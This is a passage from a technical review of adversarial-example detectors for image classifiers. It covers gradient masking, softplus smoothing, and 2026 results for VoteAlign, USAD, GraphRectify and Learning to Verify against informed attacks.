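and then tests the finished picture on the original network. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) uses softplus networks throughout its experiments for the same reason. An attacker of the cross-model test has a related task: change the output while keeping the relation between the gradients roughly the same.

The amount of smoothing matters because a large β approximates ReLU closely but concentrates the curvature in a narrow band around the kink. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that the second derivative of softplus has an upper limit, which is β/4 in the notation above. In the two-pixel example, β = 10 gives a clear signal at (0, 0), where the cosine rises by about 0.3 per unit of v. With β = 100, the rate is below 10^−11, which is too small to be useful in practice.

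The problem is harder to notice with loss gradients. Cross-entropy has its own curvature because the probabilities change with the image, so software can return a nonzero derivative for the cosine even in a ReLU network. This derivative accounts for the changing probabilities but not for the jumps in the score gradients. An attack that follows it may run without errors and still miss most of what changes the cosine. Networks with smooth activation functions, such as the GELU common in vision transformers, avoid this problem.

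An attack on the gradient test may therefore fail because the attack is weak rather than because the test is robust. Schwinn and colleagues' direct attack on their gradient matrix was probably weak, and gradient masking made the multi-resolution self-ensemble look robust. A tester can check for masking by changing the picture slightly and seeing whether the cosine changes as the computed derivative predicts. The attack should also succeed nearly every time when the perturbation budget is very large. If it doesn't, its failure at a small budget is weak evidence that the detector works.

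### Evaluation practice in 2026

Recent papers cover different kinds of attacker. The table lists their main results for attackers who know about the detector and for those who don't. The rows aren't a ranking, because the papers use different models, data, budgets and measures.

| Detector | Attack on the classifier only | Attack on classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | 99.97% detected, 27 false alarms in 100,000 | Not tested |
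| USAD, batches of 10 | 100% of batches detected | 81.8% of batches detected |
| GraphRectify | No result given | AUC 0.877, detection accuracy 70.8% |
| Learning to Verify, maximum norm | No result given | AUC 0.79–0.81, 51–57% of attacks pass |

VoteAlign has by far the best figures. Wan and Yang tested it on five attacks with a perturbation budget of 3/255 and detected at least 99.48% of the successful adversarial images from each. On 40-step PGD, the best rival detected 95.56% and raised 89 false alarms. All five attacks target only the classifier, so the results don't show how often an attacker who knows about the detector could evade it.

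VoteAlign flags a picture only if its average score passes a threshold and a separate linear classifier agrees. In a comparison of the detector's parts, this second check removed 62% of the false alarms and let through very few extra attacks. But it could make evasion easier, because an informed attacker has to get past only one of the two checks. In the combination of three detectors that He and colleagues tested, any one detector could flag a picture.

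*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports results for attackers who know about the detector and attackers who don't. The method checks whether a batch of pictures differs statistically from clean ones, with a false-alarm rate of about 5% per batch. It combines two tests, one of the spread of the pictures' features and one of how those features respond to random noise. In batches of 10 CIFAR-10 pictures with a budget of 4/255, an informed attack lowered the detection rate from 100% to 18.6% for the spread test alone, and from 48.6% to 38.8% for the noise test alone.

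The combined test still detected 81.8% of the batches. This is surprisingly high, since two independent tests with rates of 18.6% and 38.8% would together catch only about half. The combination may be stronger than its parts, or the more complicated statistic may have been harder to optimise in the attack. With 20 pictures, the combined test detected 99.8% of the batches.

An attacker can also hide altered pictures among clean ones. With ordinary PGD and batches of 50, USAD detected 90% of batches that were 60% clean but only 35% of those that were 80% clean. A single altered picture in a large batch would probably go unnoticed.

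*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts a detector built for one classifier to work with another. Without adaptation, the transferred detector's average AUC was 0.299, worse than guessing, which fits with different networks' hidden features having no common axes. After adaptation, the AUC averaged 0.877 over four informed attacks, with 0.836 for one-step FGSM and 0.912 for the 100-step attack. More steps with the same budget should make evasion easier, so the longer attack was probably aimed too much at fooling the classifier and too little at evading the detector. The average is therefore best read as an upper limit on the detector's AUC against informed attacks.

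The most relevant results on comparing models come from a detector that compares their predictions. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps one classifier fixed and trains a second network, the verifier, on images designed to fool both. The detector flags an image if the verifier gives the classifier's label a low probability. With a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 and about 5% false positives, the detector missed 51% to 57% of successful attacks. Four older detectors missed 97% to 100% when the attack targeted their own scores.

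Without the training on attacks, 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 passed. Comparing ordinary models may not always fail so badly, because this verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, and separately trained models would have less in common.

The verifier was much weaker against an attack that limited the Euclidean length of the change to 3.0. About 95% of these attacks passed on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, compared with 38% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Part of the difference may come from the limit itself. On a 32-by-32-pixel picture, changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of only 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 is much looser than a limit of 8/255 per value. On a full-size STL-10 picture, 96 pixels across, the same change has a length of 5.2, so 3.0 is the tighter limit.
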